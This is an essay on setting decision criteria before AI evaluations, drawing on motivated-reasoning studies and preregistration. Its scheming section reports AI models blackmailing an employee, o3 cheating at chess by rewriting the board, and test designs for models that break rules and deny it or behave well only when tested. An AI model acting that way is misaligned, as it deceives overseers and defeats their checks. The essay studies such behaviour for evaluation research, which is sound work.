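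A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. "I will worry if the model can solve more than a third of such tasks" might refer to the score on these 120 tasks, in which case 41 is enough. Or it might refer to the model's success rate on all tasks of this kind, of which these are a sample. A standard significance test would then not rule out a true rate of one third until the model had solved about 50. IDinsight's *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence* describes the same difficulty with a minister who wants to know whether a programme's effect exceeds 0.2. Unless the sample is huge, the measured effect has to be much larger than 0.2 before the usual statistics will confirm that the true effect exceeds 0.2, which is probably not what the minister had in mind. Whoever sets the limit should say which they mean.

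Finally, the person may answer that the result would change their belief but not their action. This isn't necessarily a problem. Patton uses the term "conceptual use" for cases where an evaluation changes how people think about a programme without leading to a decision. He cites a survey of 332 Canadian evaluations in which 65% reported such use and 55% reported a direct effect on decisions. The evaluator should ask why the new belief wouldn't change the action. Sometimes the person lacks the authority to act, and the evaluator has been interviewing the wrong person. Sometimes a contract already fixes the launch date. If the sponsor wants the result only for their own understanding, the plan should say so.

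### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to recommend parts of this, and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) comes closest to recommending all of it. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), reports INESIA's advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or expertise. INESIA advises them to settle who will use the work and for which decision, then ask "what results would actually change the next step", and only then start light testing to see whether there is anything worth pursuing. The order matters because the light testing is a pilot, and anyone who answers the question after seeing it already knows part of the result.

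INESIA belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes that issued its own guidance in July 2026. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* requires evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. They should establish why they are doing the evaluation, define precisely what they want to measure, and check that the test measures it. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. The first of the draft's three parts covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution to the network's series, adds that reports should state an evaluation's intent and the uses it is meant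 to inform.

An objective is much easier to state than a result that would change a decision. One of the network's example purposes is to assess the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks. The head of product could write that down in good faith, meet the requirement and still release the model whatever its score. The network's section on objectives does not require evaluators to find out which results would alter a decision, and the interpretation of results is outside the document's scope. The document also excludes red-team exercises, most tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the evaluations where people argue most about what a result means. INESIA asks the right question, but AISI's short summary gives no method for getting an honest answer from a sponsor who would prefer not to give one.

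Some AI safety researchers apply a broader check to proposed evaluations, using four criteria. The test should be rigorous, and simple enough for onlookers to see that its designers could not have steered it. It should give information over a wide range of ability, not only around one threshold, and it should concern something that many people already find worrying. Finally, somebody should know what they would do about the result. The hacking test does well on rigour and public concern. Its single limit of 50 does badly on range, since models may soon pass it by a wide margin, and people's answers would then not distinguish a score of 60 from one of 110. The mock reports partly fix this, because they record what people would do at several scores.

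### A worked case: tests for scheming

The question matters more for tests of "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want, than for most evaluations. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on scheming up to mid-2025 and found no "clear theory of what would constitute evidence for this phenomenon". The twelve researchers, all of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

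They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her keepers, who had raised her almost as a daughter, took this as evidence of real language. But no one had said beforehand what an ape without language would do, so nobody could tell whether Washoe had named the swan or had signed "water" and "bird" because both were in front of her.

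The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes in Africa. Then he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace had found a duller explanation that the earlier studies couldn't rule out, which was that apes sign more or less at random until they get what they want. The field lost its funding after he published.

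Summerfield and colleagues saw similar gaps in the work on AI. In one well-known experiment, a model playing an office assistant blackmailed an employee who was having an affair, but the experimenters had closed off other ways of reaching its goal. In another, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that they did, which is also what an obedient model would do. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model might make such a move because it plays badly. But Summerfield and colleagues accepted that the model o3 had plainly tried to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. They also praised a study by the AI company Anthropic that compared two nearly identical situations, only one of which led the model to expect retraining.

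The critique mostly addresses worried researchers, but sceptics can also take advantage when no criteria are set in advance. Because current models act only when given an input, a sceptic can blame any bad behaviour on the prompt, just as a believer can find a plan in any odd sentence. The evaluator therefore needs both to say, before the work starts, what evidence would change their minds.

Imagine that they agree to dispute this claim: "Without anyone telling it to, this model will sometimes work against its developers' wishes and hide the fact." The worried researcher is 60% sure that it is true, and the sceptic 10%. Their first written answers might be:

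> *Researcher:* I would be less worried if the model never schemed. But a scheming model would behave well in a test, so a clean result would not reassure me.
>
> *Sceptic:* I would believe it if the model schemed without any prompting.

The researcher is counting evidence in one direction only. The evaluator asks which clean result would be convincing, and the researcher proposes that the team train a second model to break rules secretly and behave well when it suspects a test. If the evaluation catches that model, the researcher will accept a clean result for the real one as evidence. The check is imperfect, because a model might hide things in ways that nobody thought to train, but it means a clean result could change the researcher's mind.

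The sceptic has asked for a result that can't happen, since a model with no prompt does nothing. When the team asks what a prompt may contain, the sceptic settles on a task that is stated once and can be completed honestly in at least one way. The sceptic also wants to know that a false denial is a lie and not a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a deceiver must privately have an accurate understanding of the facts. The team can check for this by showing the model the same record of events in a setting where it has nothing to hide, and asking what happened. If the model answers correctly there but falsely in the test, ignorance is unlikely to explain the false answer.

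The evaluator can now design three versions of the test. In the "pressed" version, the prompt orders the model to reach its goal at all costs. The "plain" version follows the sceptic's rules. The "trivial" version has the same conflict between instructions, but over something harmless. This idea comes from the critique, which suggests telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. In each version, the team counts the runs in which the model breaks a rule and then falsely denies it. Both people read four mock results and write down how likely they think each one is and how sure of the claim they would be after seeing it. The figures are invented.

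| Rule broken and denied: pressed / plain / trivial | Researcher: chance of result | Researcher: belief afterwards | Sceptic: chance of result | Sceptic: belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / below 1% / below 1% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 30% / 12% / 12% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 30% / 12% / below 1% | 40% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| below 1% in all three | 20% | 30% | 30% | 3% |

Both sets of answers are consistent, since each person's later beliefs average out to their starting belief (the sceptic's to within a rounding error). They also show which results could settle the argument. The third result would move the sceptic from 10% to 60%, because neither pressure nor general confusion explains it. The fourth would halve the researcher's belief, if the test had caught the deliberately trained model. The second would change neither person's belief much, because a model that misleads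 people about desserts as often as about its developers' wishes probably has a general problem with conflicting instructions.

They should then write down what they would do after each result. After the third, the sceptic might agree that the developer should keep the model away from its own monitoring systems until it has found the cause. After the fourth, the researcher might stop asking for a delay and ask only for the evaluation to be repeated on the next model.

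After the first result, they would still disagree about what to do, even if their beliefs came closer. The researcher could say that a model willing to deceive when told to is dangerous, whatever it would do unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that such a model does pose a risk, but of a different order, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That offers some reassurance to its developers, but less to people whose enemies can also use it. The two participants might still agree to restrict who can give the model such instructions, without settling whether to call its behaviour scheming.

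Another objection is that one clear case should be enough when the worst outcome is so bad. One case can show that something happens, but not how often. The critique compares it with a tennis player wrongly calling one serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake. So the researcher's criterion has to be a rate under stated conditions, with the striking transcripts as illustrations.

Researchers also worry about speed. Summerfield and colleagues conceded that AI models, unlike apes, improve every few months, and that waiting for every possible control could make a study useless by the time it appeared. They still thought the field was too hasty. They based that verdict on papers about models that developers have since replaced, so it isn't evidence of how today's models behave. Asking participants what would change their minds, at least, adds little delay, because they can write their criteria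 while the engineers are still building the test.

The hardest objection is that if scheming could be catastrophic, perhaps researchers should accept weak evidence of it so that precautions come in time. Summerfield and colleagues answered that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence leads to groupthink, and that poor work damages the credibility of the whole field. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect what researchers believe, but someone who puts the chance of scheming at only 10% can still demand precautions, just as the board would delay a model that it thinks is probably safe. Written answers make this difference between belief and action easier to see, because the sceptic has to put the 10% in one box and what they would do about it in another.

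## Do people keep to the answers they give in advance?

An answer signed in advance is useful only if the person who signed it still follows it when the score comes in. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, the economists Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested something similar on American political opinions. They asked some people how a fact would change their views if it were true, and told others that it was true. People said the fact would change their views, but those who learned it gave much the same answers as people who had never heard it. Those who had predicted their reaction before learning the fact mostly did react that way, as long as the researchers asked them exactly the same question again.

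### Nine political issues

Lilley and Wheaton recruited 2,000 people from a nationally representative US panel. Each person considered five issues chosen at random from nine: affirmative action, climate change, crime in cities run by each party, economic mobility, gun control, the Olympics, racial bias in policing, taxes on the top 1%, and transgender participation in sports. On each issue, people first guessed a relevant fact. For crime, they learned that the two largest cities with Democratic mayors averaged 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020, then guessed the rate for the two largest with Republican mayors. The answer was 13.5, according to *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, UCLA Anderson Review's account of the study.

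The computer then put each person into one of three groups for that issue. The control group rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime. The information group learned the true murder rate before answering. The hypothetical group saw three possible rates on separate pages and said what they would think if each were true. One of the three was the true rate, but nobody told them so.

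To compare the groups, Lilley and Wheaton rescaled the answers so that a higher number always meant a view closer to where the fact pointed. They then estimated an equation of this form:

answer = α + β × (information group) + γ × (hypothetical group)

Here α is the control group's average, β is how far the fact moved the people who learned it, and γ is how far people said it would move them. If people predicted their own reactions correctly, β and γ would be equal. In the survey, γ was clearly above zero, while β was too small to tell apart from zero. Wheaton told UCLA Anderson Review that people say they will change their views a lot and "then they actually don't do that at all". "At all" is slightly too strong, since a survey can miss a small effect.

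The gap was widest for unwelcome facts. Republicans accounted for most of it on murder rates, and Democrats for most of it on facts that were awkward for Democrats. The gap was statistically significant on five of the nine issues when each was analyzed separately. The other four may have had too few respondents for a significant result, since each issue had only about 1,100 across the three groups.

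At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true facts too, and answered two questions on each issue. One was a question they had already answered hypothetically, such as whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime. The other was new but closely related, such as whether they supported rehabilitation over prison. A week later, Lilley and Wheaton asked everyone again.

| When people answered | Question they had answered in advance | Closely related question |
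|---|---|---|
| Same survey, after learning the fact | Little or no gap between claim and behaviour | Almost as large a gap as among people who gave no advance answer |
| One week later | A wider gap than before, but narrower than on the related question | A wide gap |

The result in the bottom row is the least certain. After a week, the advantage of having answered in advance was statistically significant under only one of the study's two scoring methods.

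### Other explanations for the gap

Some people in the survey said that the fact would make no difference to their opinion. Lilley and Wheaton are careful not to call these people motivated reasoners. Someone who thinks great wealth is unjust can consistently support higher taxes on the top 1% and say that the share of income tax this group already pays is irrelevant. Under the study's definition, a motivated reasoner must say that a fact would change their view and then not change it. A sponsor who says that a hacking score has no bearing on the release has therefore not shown any bias.

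Someone who doesn't keep to their advance answer may only have predicted badly. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports an experiment in which people predicted how many paintings they would need to see before making up their minds. They expected to need many more than people actually did, although they knew exactly what the task involved. They underestimated how quickly evidence would settle the matter, whereas Lilley and Wheaton's respondents overestimated how far it would change their views. For an evaluator, an advance answer therefore works better as a promise than as a prediction of what somebody will think.

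The format of the survey may also have widened the gap. People who read three murder rates in a row can see that the researchers expect their answers to vary with the number, and may vary them for that reason. The information group saw only one number and could doubt it, whereas people answering a hypothetical question are supposed to take the number as given. Lilley and Wheaton tried to limit such doubts by attributing each figure, real or hypothetical, to the same named source, such as NASA or the FBI. But they classed a fact as unwelcome to one party if it was closer to the other party's typical guess, so the unwelcome facts were usually the more surprising ones, and people have an honest reason to doubt a surprising figure.

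Some people may have kept to their answers only to look consistent. When Lilley and Wheaton registered the experiment, they wrote that success on the question people had already answered, with less success on the related one, would suggest "a demand effect rather than a true de-biasing". A demand effect occurs when people give the answer they think the researcher expects, in this case by staying consistent. They found this pattern, yet the 2024 paper describes it as de-biasing and does not repeat the warning. In their partial defence, the registration also said that pressure to look consistent should mostly fade within a week, and some of the effect did last that long. Still, most of the effect probably came from people staying consistent, and a smaller part from a real change of mind.

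Consistency with an earlier answer may be enough for a release decision. If a head of product holds a model back only because breaking a signed promise would be embarrassing, the model still isn't released. Consistency is less useful when the decision depends on continued conviction, such as when the same person has to spend the next six months paying for safeguards they don't believe the model needs.

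### Choosing the standard before seeing the case

People can also commit to a standard of judgment without saying what they will conclude. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), using applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. For the job of police chief, they varied whether the man or the woman had street experience or formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever the man had, although they did not rate him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description. When participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

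The finding has not held up well, although it fits the head of product closely, since someone can adopt the criterion "the tasks must include defenders" after seeing who benefits from it. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police-chief experiment with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). This time male participants favoured the women. Independent scientists who forecast the results had expected men to favour male candidates by about a third of a standard deviation.

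The replication used materials from the first of the 2005 experiments and from a 2007 follow-up, so it did not directly test commitment. It still weakens the case for commitment, because it did not find the bias that commitment was meant to remove. As in the original study, participants who thought of themselves as especially objective adjusted the job criteria to suit one sex, but this time they favored women instead of men. Writing the criteria down first would guard against that too.

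*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides firmer support. Parents and people who expected to have children read about scientific studies of whether day care is worse for children than care at home. The studies either assigned children to a type of care at random or compared statistically similar children. People who had made no commitment criticised the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Others said which method they considered more valid before learning the results. Their judgments of the evidence were not linked to their prior beliefs, and they changed their beliefs more than the people who had made no commitment.

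Some of these parents believed that home care was better but used day care, or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. A smaller experiment in 2011 had found that such people judged the studies according to their hopes. Tierney and colleagues analysed Ebersole's data and found that such people instead judged the studies according to what they already believed. Parents also reasoned much like people who only expected to have children, so having a child in day care made no visible difference.

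If belief alone can distort how people judge a method, then people's expectations can bias an evaluation as well as their wishes. The safety researcher may be too quick to criticise a test that clears a model, even if they dread finding that it is dangerous, because they expected a different result. The evaluator should therefore ask the researcher to approve the test's method in advance, as the head of product has to.

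### Considering the opposite and answering to an audience

*Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, tested a remedy that people can use after the result has arrived. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment had read two studies of whether it deters murder, one favourable and one unfavourable. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done, and reported more extreme views afterwards. In 1984 the researchers used the same kind of materials and told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side, and those participants did not show the bias.

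Intending to be fair did not help, probably because people who are explaining away a result already feel objective. A specific comparison gave them something to check. The mock reports with scores of 0, 30, 50 and 90 use the same idea before the test. Their advantage over the 1984 instruction is that nobody has to imagine the opposite result while looking at the real one.

The other familiar remedy is to make people justify their judgments to someone else. Philip Tetlock's early experiments, which Kunda reviewed, suggested that this helps only if people know about it before they see the evidence. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a later review of the research by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, found that advance warning is not enough. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't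 know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, value accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgment than about which judgment they reached.

People who know what their audience thinks tend to drift towards that view. If they have already committed themselves to a decision, having to justify it leads them to look for arguments in its favour. Both problems arise in a product review when the chief executive has already announced the launch date, because the staff know which answer the chief executive wants and the company has committed itself publicly. An outside panel would come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend if it had not given its own view of the model and asked only to see how the sponsor got from the score to the decision.

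This finding is in some tension with the signed page, because a written commitment could itself give people something to defend. What they commit to matters. Somebody who signs "the model is safe" will have to defend that position against a bad score, whereas signing "above 50, I will hold the release" lets them stay consistent by acting on the score.

### How common is motivated reasoning?

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in a 2020 paper, which Lilley and Wheaton discuss at length, that much of the older evidence for motivated reasoning has a flaw. Information that conflicts with people's politics usually also conflicts with what they already believe, and people who aren't sure how reliable a source is should trust it less when it reports something they consider unlikely. They could therefore distrust the source even if they didn't want either answer to be true.

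The numbers can be striking. Suppose the head of product is 90% sure that the model is safe and, separately, 70% sure that the hacking test is sound. A sound test always gives the right verdict, and a faulty one flags half of all models at random. Safe models then account for 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.135 of the chance of a flag. Dangerous ones account for 0.10 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.085, which makes 0.22 in all. So:

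P(test is sound | flag) = (0.10 × 0.70) / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

P(test is sound | pass) = (0.90 × 0.70) / 0.78 ≈ 0.81

P(model is safe | flag) = 0.135 / 0.22 ≈ 0.61

The head of product should be 81% sure that the test is sound after a pass, but only 32% sure after a flag. A critic who began 90% sure that the model was dangerous should be 32% sure of the test after a pass and 81% sure after a flag. An observer would probably think both were rationalising, even though both were following Bayes' theorem. However, the same calculation requires the head of product's confidence that the model is safe to fall from 90% to 61% after a flag, so dismissing the test and remaining 90% sure would violate the theorem.

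Lilley and Wheaton avoided the problem by comparing how far people's views moved with how far those people had said a fact would move them, instead of with a researcher's idea of how far they ought to move. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, instead vary whether people see real endorsements of ballot measures before or after other information. Under Bayes' theorem, two pieces of evidence should leave a person with the same belief whichever comes first. If learning which party supports a proposal changes how people treat the next argument they read, the order will affect their final belief.

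Other researchers have found that people move towards evidence more readily than the theory of motivated reasoning suggests. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist who trained among the theory's leading proponents recalls studies of Covid-19 misinformation, in the United States and abroad, in which even sceptics often moved towards the evidence. To test the theory under more favourable conditions, the researcher and Patrick Liu asked people which issues they cared about most and used a language model to write arguments against their positions. Mildly worded arguments made people less certain of their views, while abusive ones made their views more extreme. The essay is a brief personal account without figures, but its distinction between mild and abusive arguments would explain how both camps could find support for their view.

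Hutmacher and colleagues also found mixed evidence in their review. Some studies show that information can shift even motivated beliefs, particularly when scientists clearly agree and people trust them. But the effects are often limited, and the reviewers suspect that people resist most when a view is central to their identity. AI evaluators can rarely point to such a scientific consensus. An engineer who has spent two years building a model may well see a judgment of its safety as a judgment of their own work.

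The largest of these studies compared political groups. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published opposing views on whether conservatives, extremists or neither group is unusually resistant to evidence. They started with 44 measures of rigidity and could agree on only one, how far people update their beliefs when they see evidence. Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. A person's political side is therefore a very poor predictor of whether they will respond to evidence.

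The rivals agreed on the method in advance but deliberately left open how large an effect would count as meaningful. They thought any precise cut-off would be arbitrary, and they wanted to argue about the interpretation afterwards. Because the difference was so small, a believer in conservative rigidity can point to its direction and a sceptic to its size. The researchers did agree that broad claims of a strong link are probably unwarranted. But a company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and can't leave the question open as researchers can with a theoretical dispute.

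### Using the answers when the score arrives

None of these experiments tested people who commission or run AI evaluations. The participants were students, parents and members of survey panels, who mostly answered alone and had little to lose. A head of product works with colleagues, answers to investors and may have a bonus that depends on the launch. Ebersole's results with parents weakly suggest that real stakes need not make the bias worse, but no parent in that study had to give up money to stay consistent. An institute that runs many evaluations could test the method directly by asking a random half of its sponsors for signed criteria. Readers who don't know which sponsors signed could then judge whether each decision followed from the score.

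For now, the most useful lesson from Lilley and Wheaton is that a commitment can be very narrow. Their respondents kept to what they had said about Democratic mayors and crime, but not to what it implied about prisons. Suppose the head of product has signed a promise to hold the release if the model solves more than 50 tasks, and it solves 57. The promise doesn't cover whether to offer a "preview" to 5,000 selected customers, whether to inform the regulator, or whether the company may still call the model its safest yet. The head of product could hold the release as promised and still decide all three as if the model had solved only 20 tasks.

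The evaluator should list the conclusions that people are likely to draw from the score and get a separate answer for each. Nobody will think of them all, but a general rule such as "Giving the model to anyone outside the company counts as a release" can cover some of the gaps. The evaluator should also get the sponsor to agree beforehand on the wording of the final report, because a sentence already chosen to describe a score of 57 is harder to soften later.

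Everyone should also reread their page when the result arrives. Lilley and Wheaton concluded that an advance answer works only if the person remembers giving it. Its influence had weakened after one week, and an evaluation can easily take two months. Rereading is a sensible but unproven precaution. Lilley and Wheaton's first registered plan, from August 2021, was for 500 people and seven issues, and it mentioned reminding people of their answers as well as asking for them. The version they registered in 2023 does not mention reminders.

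The best time to let people revise their answers is just before anyone sees the score. The evaluator hands back the signed pages and asks whether each person still stands by theirs. Sometimes people will have a good reason to change an answer, perhaps because a rival has released a similar model or a hospital has suffered a serious attack since they signed. They can write down the change and the reason while they still don't know whom it will favour. Then the evaluator reveals the score, and everyone answers the questions on their own page in writing before the group discusses anything.

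New objections will still come up, and some will be valid. The team may find that a software fault, which nobody could have predicted, let the model see the solutions to ten tasks. The evaluator can ask anyone who objects the question from the capital punishment study: would you have raised this if the score had been 20? Someone who would also have rejected a reassuring score because of the fault is applying a standard. If they would have accepted that score, the group can correct the ten tasks and still hold them to the limit they signed.

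The evaluator should ask this politely. If the experiments in *The Fairest Test* are a guide, a head of product who feels attacked in front of colleagues may become more certain that the model is safe.

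## How do the answers go into a preregistration?

A signed page records what each person will conclude from a score, but not how the evaluators will produce the score. A preregistration can commit them to both in advance. Psychologists took up the practice after large projects repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that in one such project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Much of the failure was blamed on researcher degrees of freedom, the choices researchers can make when analyzing their data.

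An ordinary preregistration concentrates on the analysis. Researchers state their hypothesis, the outcome they will measure, the data they will leave out and the statistical test they will run. They can do all of this properly without anyone saying what result would change their mind. Suppose the hacking team registers the sentence "We will test, at the 5% level, whether the model's success rate on tasks of this kind exceeds one third." The model then solves 57 of the 120 tasks, and the result is significant. The head of product can agree that the rate exceeds one third and still release the model, because the team never specified what such a rate would mean.

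Academic studies often have the same gap. They usually test a "null hypothesis" that there is no effect, which the researcher seldom believed. A significant result supports the researcher's theory, and the researcher can blame a non-significant one on a small sample. The plan names a hypothesis that the data could reject, but it isn't the theory the researcher cares about.

### A clause that joins result, conclusion and action

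The missing clause comes from the signed pages: each person's disconfirmation criterion and what they have promised to do. For the hacking test it might read:

> This evaluation tests the claim that the model, with its safeguards on, will not enable a person with no hacking experience to break into a small company's network. If the model solves more than 50 of the 120 tasks, the head of product will stop making that claim inside and outside the company, and will hold the release until new safeguards bring the score to 50 or below on tasks the developers have not seen. If it solves 50 or fewer, the safety researcher will stop asking for a delay on these grounds. If software faults spoil more than six tasks, the run will count for neither side and the team will repeat it once.

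The test includes unseen tasks because developers could otherwise patch the model against the 120 they know. The last sentence prevents either side from citing a few crashed tasks to dismiss the whole run after seeing the score.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used rules of this kind for a real decision. Wu runs AI agents that write daily digests, and they sometimes turned an internal error into a fluent, false report. In one case, a captured error page became an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu built an automated observer to catch such reports and first ran it in "shadow mode", where its warnings had no effect. Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for letting the warnings lower quality scores and alert a person: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either a confirmed catch or a period with no warnings at all, and almost no running cost on quiet days.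 All three held, so Wu let the warnings take effect in July 2026.

A second set of rules limited what Wu could claim afterwards. The observer raised no warnings in 12 days of live running, so its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was zero divided by zero. The rules required Wu to report this as undefined rather than as a perfect record with no false alarms. Wu also had to leave out the day of the switch, which was the most tempting day to include.

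The rules did more to keep the report honest than to improve the decision. An observer that was never connected would have met all three conditions, since it would raise no false alarms and cost nothing. This was a real danger. While preparing the switch, Wu found that the setting meant to turn enforcement on never reached the program, and on the first live day the warnings arrived too late to affect the scores. Wu did have separate evidence that the observer worked, because in an offline test it caught all six old failures, though it missed all four of a new kind. A stronger condition would have required the observer to catch an error deliberately planted during the shadow period.

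### Limits that nothing can fail, or nothing can pass

Calculating what a useless system would score can show whether a limit is too low. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, trained a small model to decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a price will rise, and registered +42 beforehand as the score to beat. The evaluation contained 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined everything would be right three times out of four and score +50, above the limit. Aggarwal had set the limit using a question set with different proportions, and disclosed the mistake, which registration had made easy to see but had not prevented.

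Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, made the opposite error and set requirements that their measuring instrument could not meet. They wanted to know whether an AI model could look at a half-finished solution to an arithmetic problem and judge if the answer would be right. They first required the model to rank candidates consistently, but when it ranked the same candidates twice, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. In a second campaign they sent identical requests a day apart and got agreement of 0.78, against a required 0.99. They stopped both times, after nearly 53,000 requests in total, without reaching their original question.

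Stopping was the right response when the judge gave contradictory verdicts, though many teams would have lowered the limit instead. But Zhu and Zhang calculate that a pilot about 2% as large would have exposed both problems at the start. They advise measuring the instrument before setting any limit for it.

That advice seems to conflict with the rule that everyone should answer before a pilot. The hacking team can follow both by piloting on a different model, which lets it learn how noisy the test is without seeing how the new model does. It might run the 120 tasks five times on a model the company released last year. If the scores range from 38 to 58, a single run can't show whether the new model is above or below 50, and the team needs more runs or a different limit.

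### Why AI experiments leave so much room

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration more than most research because they involve many choices and cost almost nothing to repeat. A psychologist also has many choices, but has to recruit and pay new participants to try another one. A standard AI benchmark is cheap to rerun, but its questions and scoring are fixed. A researcher studying an AI agent's behavior can change the instructions, the model version, the number of retries or how refusals are treated, and see the effect within seconds for a few pennies. Readers see only the version the researcher chose to report.

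To show how much this matters, Vaccaro looked for anchoring in AI models. Anchoring is a well-known human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three framings of the instructions, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outlying answers:

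9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment

On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from clearly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all anchor much as people do and present their agreement as a robustness check, while another researcher could pick three that don't.

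Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether AI models anchor. Some of the spread must come from real differences between models and questions, and some from chance. The exercise therefore shows how much freedom a researcher has, but it doesn't measure how often researchers abuse it.

The team has the same freedom in scoring the hacking test. Suppose the model has a one-in-three chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it should solve about 40, which is under the limit of 50. If the team allows two independent attempts and counts either success, the chance of solving a task rises to 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and the expected score rises to about 67. Both rules are defensible, since a real attacker can try again but also risks getting caught. A clause that specifies "more than 50 tasks" but not the number of attempts therefore doesn't settle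 whether the model exceeds the limit.

Vaccaro's proposed template would close most of these gaps. Researchers using it state the exact version of the model, its settings, the date they used it and the exact wording of every instruction. They also state how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers and how often they will retry. If an AI model will mark the answers, they specify its version and instructions too. They name the main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it, and separate hypothesis tests from exploratory analyses. If they plan to check a finding on several models, they must list all the models beforehand and report them all afterwards.

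In the template, researchers also report how many wordings they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Readers should know this because the researchers may have chosen the wording that gave the result they expected, though trying 15 wordings before choosing one is often just careful preparation. The sponsor's page includes the same information under results already seen, so an evaluator can copy it across.

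Some studies need to change partway through, and the template allows this if the researchers write the rule beforehand. For example, they might say they will give the model more context if it gets fewer than 20% of pilot questions right, and switch to a harder set if it gets more than 90% right. A release evaluation could use a similar rule to add tasks when a model solves nearly all of them. The evaluation would still need a separate clause about the release, because Vaccaro's rule for interpretation covers only what the result means.

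### Committing before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Researchers perfect their method on current models, register it with a description of which future models will qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that any developer releases. Because that model didn't exist when they registered, they can't have tuned the method to it or run the real experiment beforehand.

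Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, AI models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots did not yet exist, so any review marked as AI was a mistake. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of wording and settings and counted a "hack" whenever a model marked at least 3% of reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

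The study used 14 models released before its preregistration in March 2026 and six released after it. For each hack, it checked whether the same combination still worked on the next model.

| | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered test on the first new model, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

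Choosing the most promising combination helped a cheating researcher only a little, since at least 60% of hacks still failed. The method also detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model did. The median wait for the next release was about ten days.

Luck may explain much of the result for the food diaries. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 on about 31% of tries. So about 69% of its "hacks" would vanish if the same model repeated the test, close to the 73% in the table. The comparison is rough, because the models weren't guessing and saw the same diaries each time. But it suggests that the protection may come largely from having to repeat the test at all. If so, diaries not yet collected might work as well as a new model. Thomas and colleagues also found that four of the six later models were open to at least one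 hack, so waiting for a better model isn't enough without committing to a method.

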